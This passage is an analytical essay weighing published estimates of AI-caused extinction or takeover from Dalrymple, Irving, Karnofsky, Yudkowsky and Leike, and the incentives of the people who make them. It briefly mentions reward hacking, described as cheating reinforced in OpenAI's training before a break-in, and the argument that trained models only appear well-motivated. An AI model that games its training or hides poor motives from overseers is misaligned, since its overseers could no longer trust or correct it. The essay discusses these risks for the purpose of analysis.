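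The choice of respondents matters even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The simple average of these figures is 10%, but the geometric mean is 1.5%, so even someone who trusted both groups equally would have to decide how to combine their estimates. Asking why the estimates differ by a factor of more than 150 is more useful than combining them.

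### Dalrymple's 5% and Irving's 50%

In January 2026, David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, which is the clearest example of a large change. Transformer adds that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so he should expect the risk to be even lower if research continues. It also notes that even a 5% risk could make AI the greatest threat humanity faces.

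This is a very large change to base on evidence from one period. If we take the middle of each range, Dalrymple's estimate of the odds of extinction fell by a factor of about twelve. To justify that, what he learned would have to be about twelve times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. Better behaviour in current models is hardly such strong evidence by itself, because many pessimists expected it too. He may have had other reasons.

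Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, appears to have moved the other way. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than people. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants AI development to pause now.

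Irving's figure isn't necessarily an increase. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report based on a British article, quotes him as saying that he concluded some years ago that the risk was between 10% and 90%, and later decided that the honest thing was to give the midpoint. He doesn't expect to go outside that range until people have either survived or not.

A 50% estimate is a legitimate way to express deep uncertainty, but readers learn little from it about the state of research. If Irving is right that nobody will settle the main disputes until it is too late, he has no reason to change his figure much when a model passes or fails a test. Someone who wants to know whether safety work is succeeding would learn more from the reasons for Dalrymple's change, even if it was too large.

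### Who gains from alarm or reassurance

Everyone who publishes an estimate has something at stake. Developers want customers and regulators to believe their products are safe, but they can also gain from making AI sound extraordinarily powerful. In September 2026, Hubinger said the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10%, and that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw these remarks as a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

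A statement is better evidence when the speaker has a reason not to make it. Marketing could plausibly explain why a company says AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the company saying it has no plan, because most investors don't want to hear that.

Suppose a company's spokesman would call its models safe 95% of the time if they were and 90% of the time if they weren't. His assurance should raise a listener's estimate that the models are safe from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose an employee would warn the public 20% of the time if the danger were real and 4% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should raise a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 50% to 83%. If her company benefited from alarm, the two rates would be closer together and her warning would count for less.

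Campaigners have a financial interest in alarm, much as companies have one in sales, because an organisation that asks for donations to prevent a catastrophe would find it hard to announce that the risk had become small. Sceptics told TVW that talk of doom distracts people from more immediate harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. The same programme quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Sceptics also have reputations and businesses to protect, so a low estimate of the risk isn't necessarily neutral.

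Independent evaluators still have close ties to the companies they evaluate. METR takes no money from AI developers, but it can't do much of its work without their cooperation. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of METR's study of Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR disclosed the offer and now requires anyone in that position to withdraw. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

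The field is small, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers. Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave his lectures in a personal capacity. Carlsmith thanks Christiano, Cotra, Hubinger, Karnofsky, Soares and Yudkowsky for comments on his report. He also says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it, which probably affects his thinking in ways he can't fully correct. Outsiders have interests too. For example, the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

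Having a stake in the answer doesn't make someone's argument wrong. It matters most when listeners have to take a claim on trust, as they do with the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report, and least when they can check the reasoning themselves.

### Six questions

Anyone who hears that humanity has a fighting chance, or has none, can ask:

1. Which outcome is the claim about?
2. How much effort does it assume people will make?
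3. By what mechanism would that outcome come about?
4. What evidence would lower the estimate?
5. What does the speaker stand to gain or lose?
6. How have the speaker's earlier claims fared?

The answers show which parts of a claim someone can check now and which depend on trusting the speaker, but they won't combine into a score.

### Leike: an automated researcher would be enough

Leike claims that the automated alignment researcher would lead to aligned superintelligence. This leaves open whether the people who controlled that superintelligence would use it well. He gives no probability. He assumes that developers keep working on the problem, and he told Transformer that a solvable problem isn't the same as a solved one. He doesn't say how much time developers would need between one model and the next, which may matter more than anything else in a race.

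His claim is strongest on mechanism, because he describes each stage of the plan and outsiders can see where it might break, particularly when researchers must judge work that has no clear right answer. This also suggests that he should become less confident if reviewers keep missing errors that teams plant in AI research, or if each new model does worse on safety work than on other work. OpenAI has already seen one case of this second problem, with GPT-6 Astra.

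Leike works for Anthropic, which sells the models he is optimistic about, and that is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company. But Hubinger also works there and is far more worried, so working at Anthropic doesn't determine a person's view. Leike's record is short and mixed. His anxious memo of early 2025 was too pessimistic about the next models, and the deadline he set at OpenAI in 2023 hasn't arrived yet. His claim is good reason to think there is a plan worth trying, but not to assign a particular probability to its success.

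### Karnofsky: better than 10%, even with little effort

Karnofsky states his assumptions more clearly than most people do. His "above 10%" chance of avoiding takeover assumes almost no growth in work on existential risk from misaligned AI, and no surprising insights from that work. Avoiding takeover is a modest outcome, since it leaves room for a war, a dictatorship or a poor future. A chance "above 10%" could still mean an 85% chance of failure.

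He granted that many readers would find the story behind his claim vague and wishful. But a 10% chance doesn't require the story to be likely, as long as there are several ways to get lucky. To refute him, a pessimist would have to show that nearly all of them fail.

Some evidence since then should lower his figure, especially developers' much heavier use of reinforcement learning. He expected that change, which is a reason to trust his judgement, but it still makes a good outcome less likely. Safety work has also grown, so conditions differ from those he described, and readers can't simply reuse his figure as today's odds.

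Karnofsky had helped to build a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, so he had a reason to believe that such work makes a difference. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was also president of the AI company Anthropic. He said he leaned heavily on conversations with Christiano and others, so his estimate and Christiano's aren't independent. Even with these doubts, the claim holds up fairly well because it is so modest. Halving Karnofsky's odds would still leave a chance of about 5%.

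### Yudkowsky: almost no chance

Yudkowsky claimed in 2022 that humanity's chance of survival was close to zero. The outcome is clear, but the assumed effort is less so, because he was predicting both that alignment is extremely difficult and that people wouldn't try very hard to solve it. Someone might accept the first prediction and reject the second. MIRI now says that a strong enough political response could prevent the catastrophe, so its pessimism applies mainly to a world that goes ahead and builds superintelligence.

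He argues that training on the appearance of good behaviour doesn't produce good motives, and that the failure becomes visible only when nobody can correct it. The cheating that OpenAI's training reinforced before the Hugging Face break-in supports the first claim. The second is about AI that doesn't exist yet.

That makes his estimate hard to lower. If good behaviour in weak models is almost no evidence of how powerful ones will behave, almost none of the good news researchers can produce today will change it. He may still be right, since some dangers give little warning, but people should treat his near-certainty as a conclusion from theory. He could make it easier to test by saying in advance which results, in interpretability for example, would change his mind. Political evidence could change the estimate sooner, since an enforced international halt would remove the condition on which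 MIRI's prediction depends.

Yudkowsky's reputation and MIRI's donations depend partly on people taking the danger seriously. But he also announced that his own organisation had failed to solve the problem, which seems unlikely to help it raise money. His predictions about how people would react have a mixed record so far. He predicted that nobody would ultimately listen to the warnings and that companies would find reasons to continue. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and cancelled a release, which is more than he seemed to expect. It then went back to building more capable models.

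Someone who finds his mechanism convincing but not his certainty might put the chance of survival at 10% instead of near zero. From there, one more bit of progress, meaning a doubling of the odds, would add about eight percentage points.
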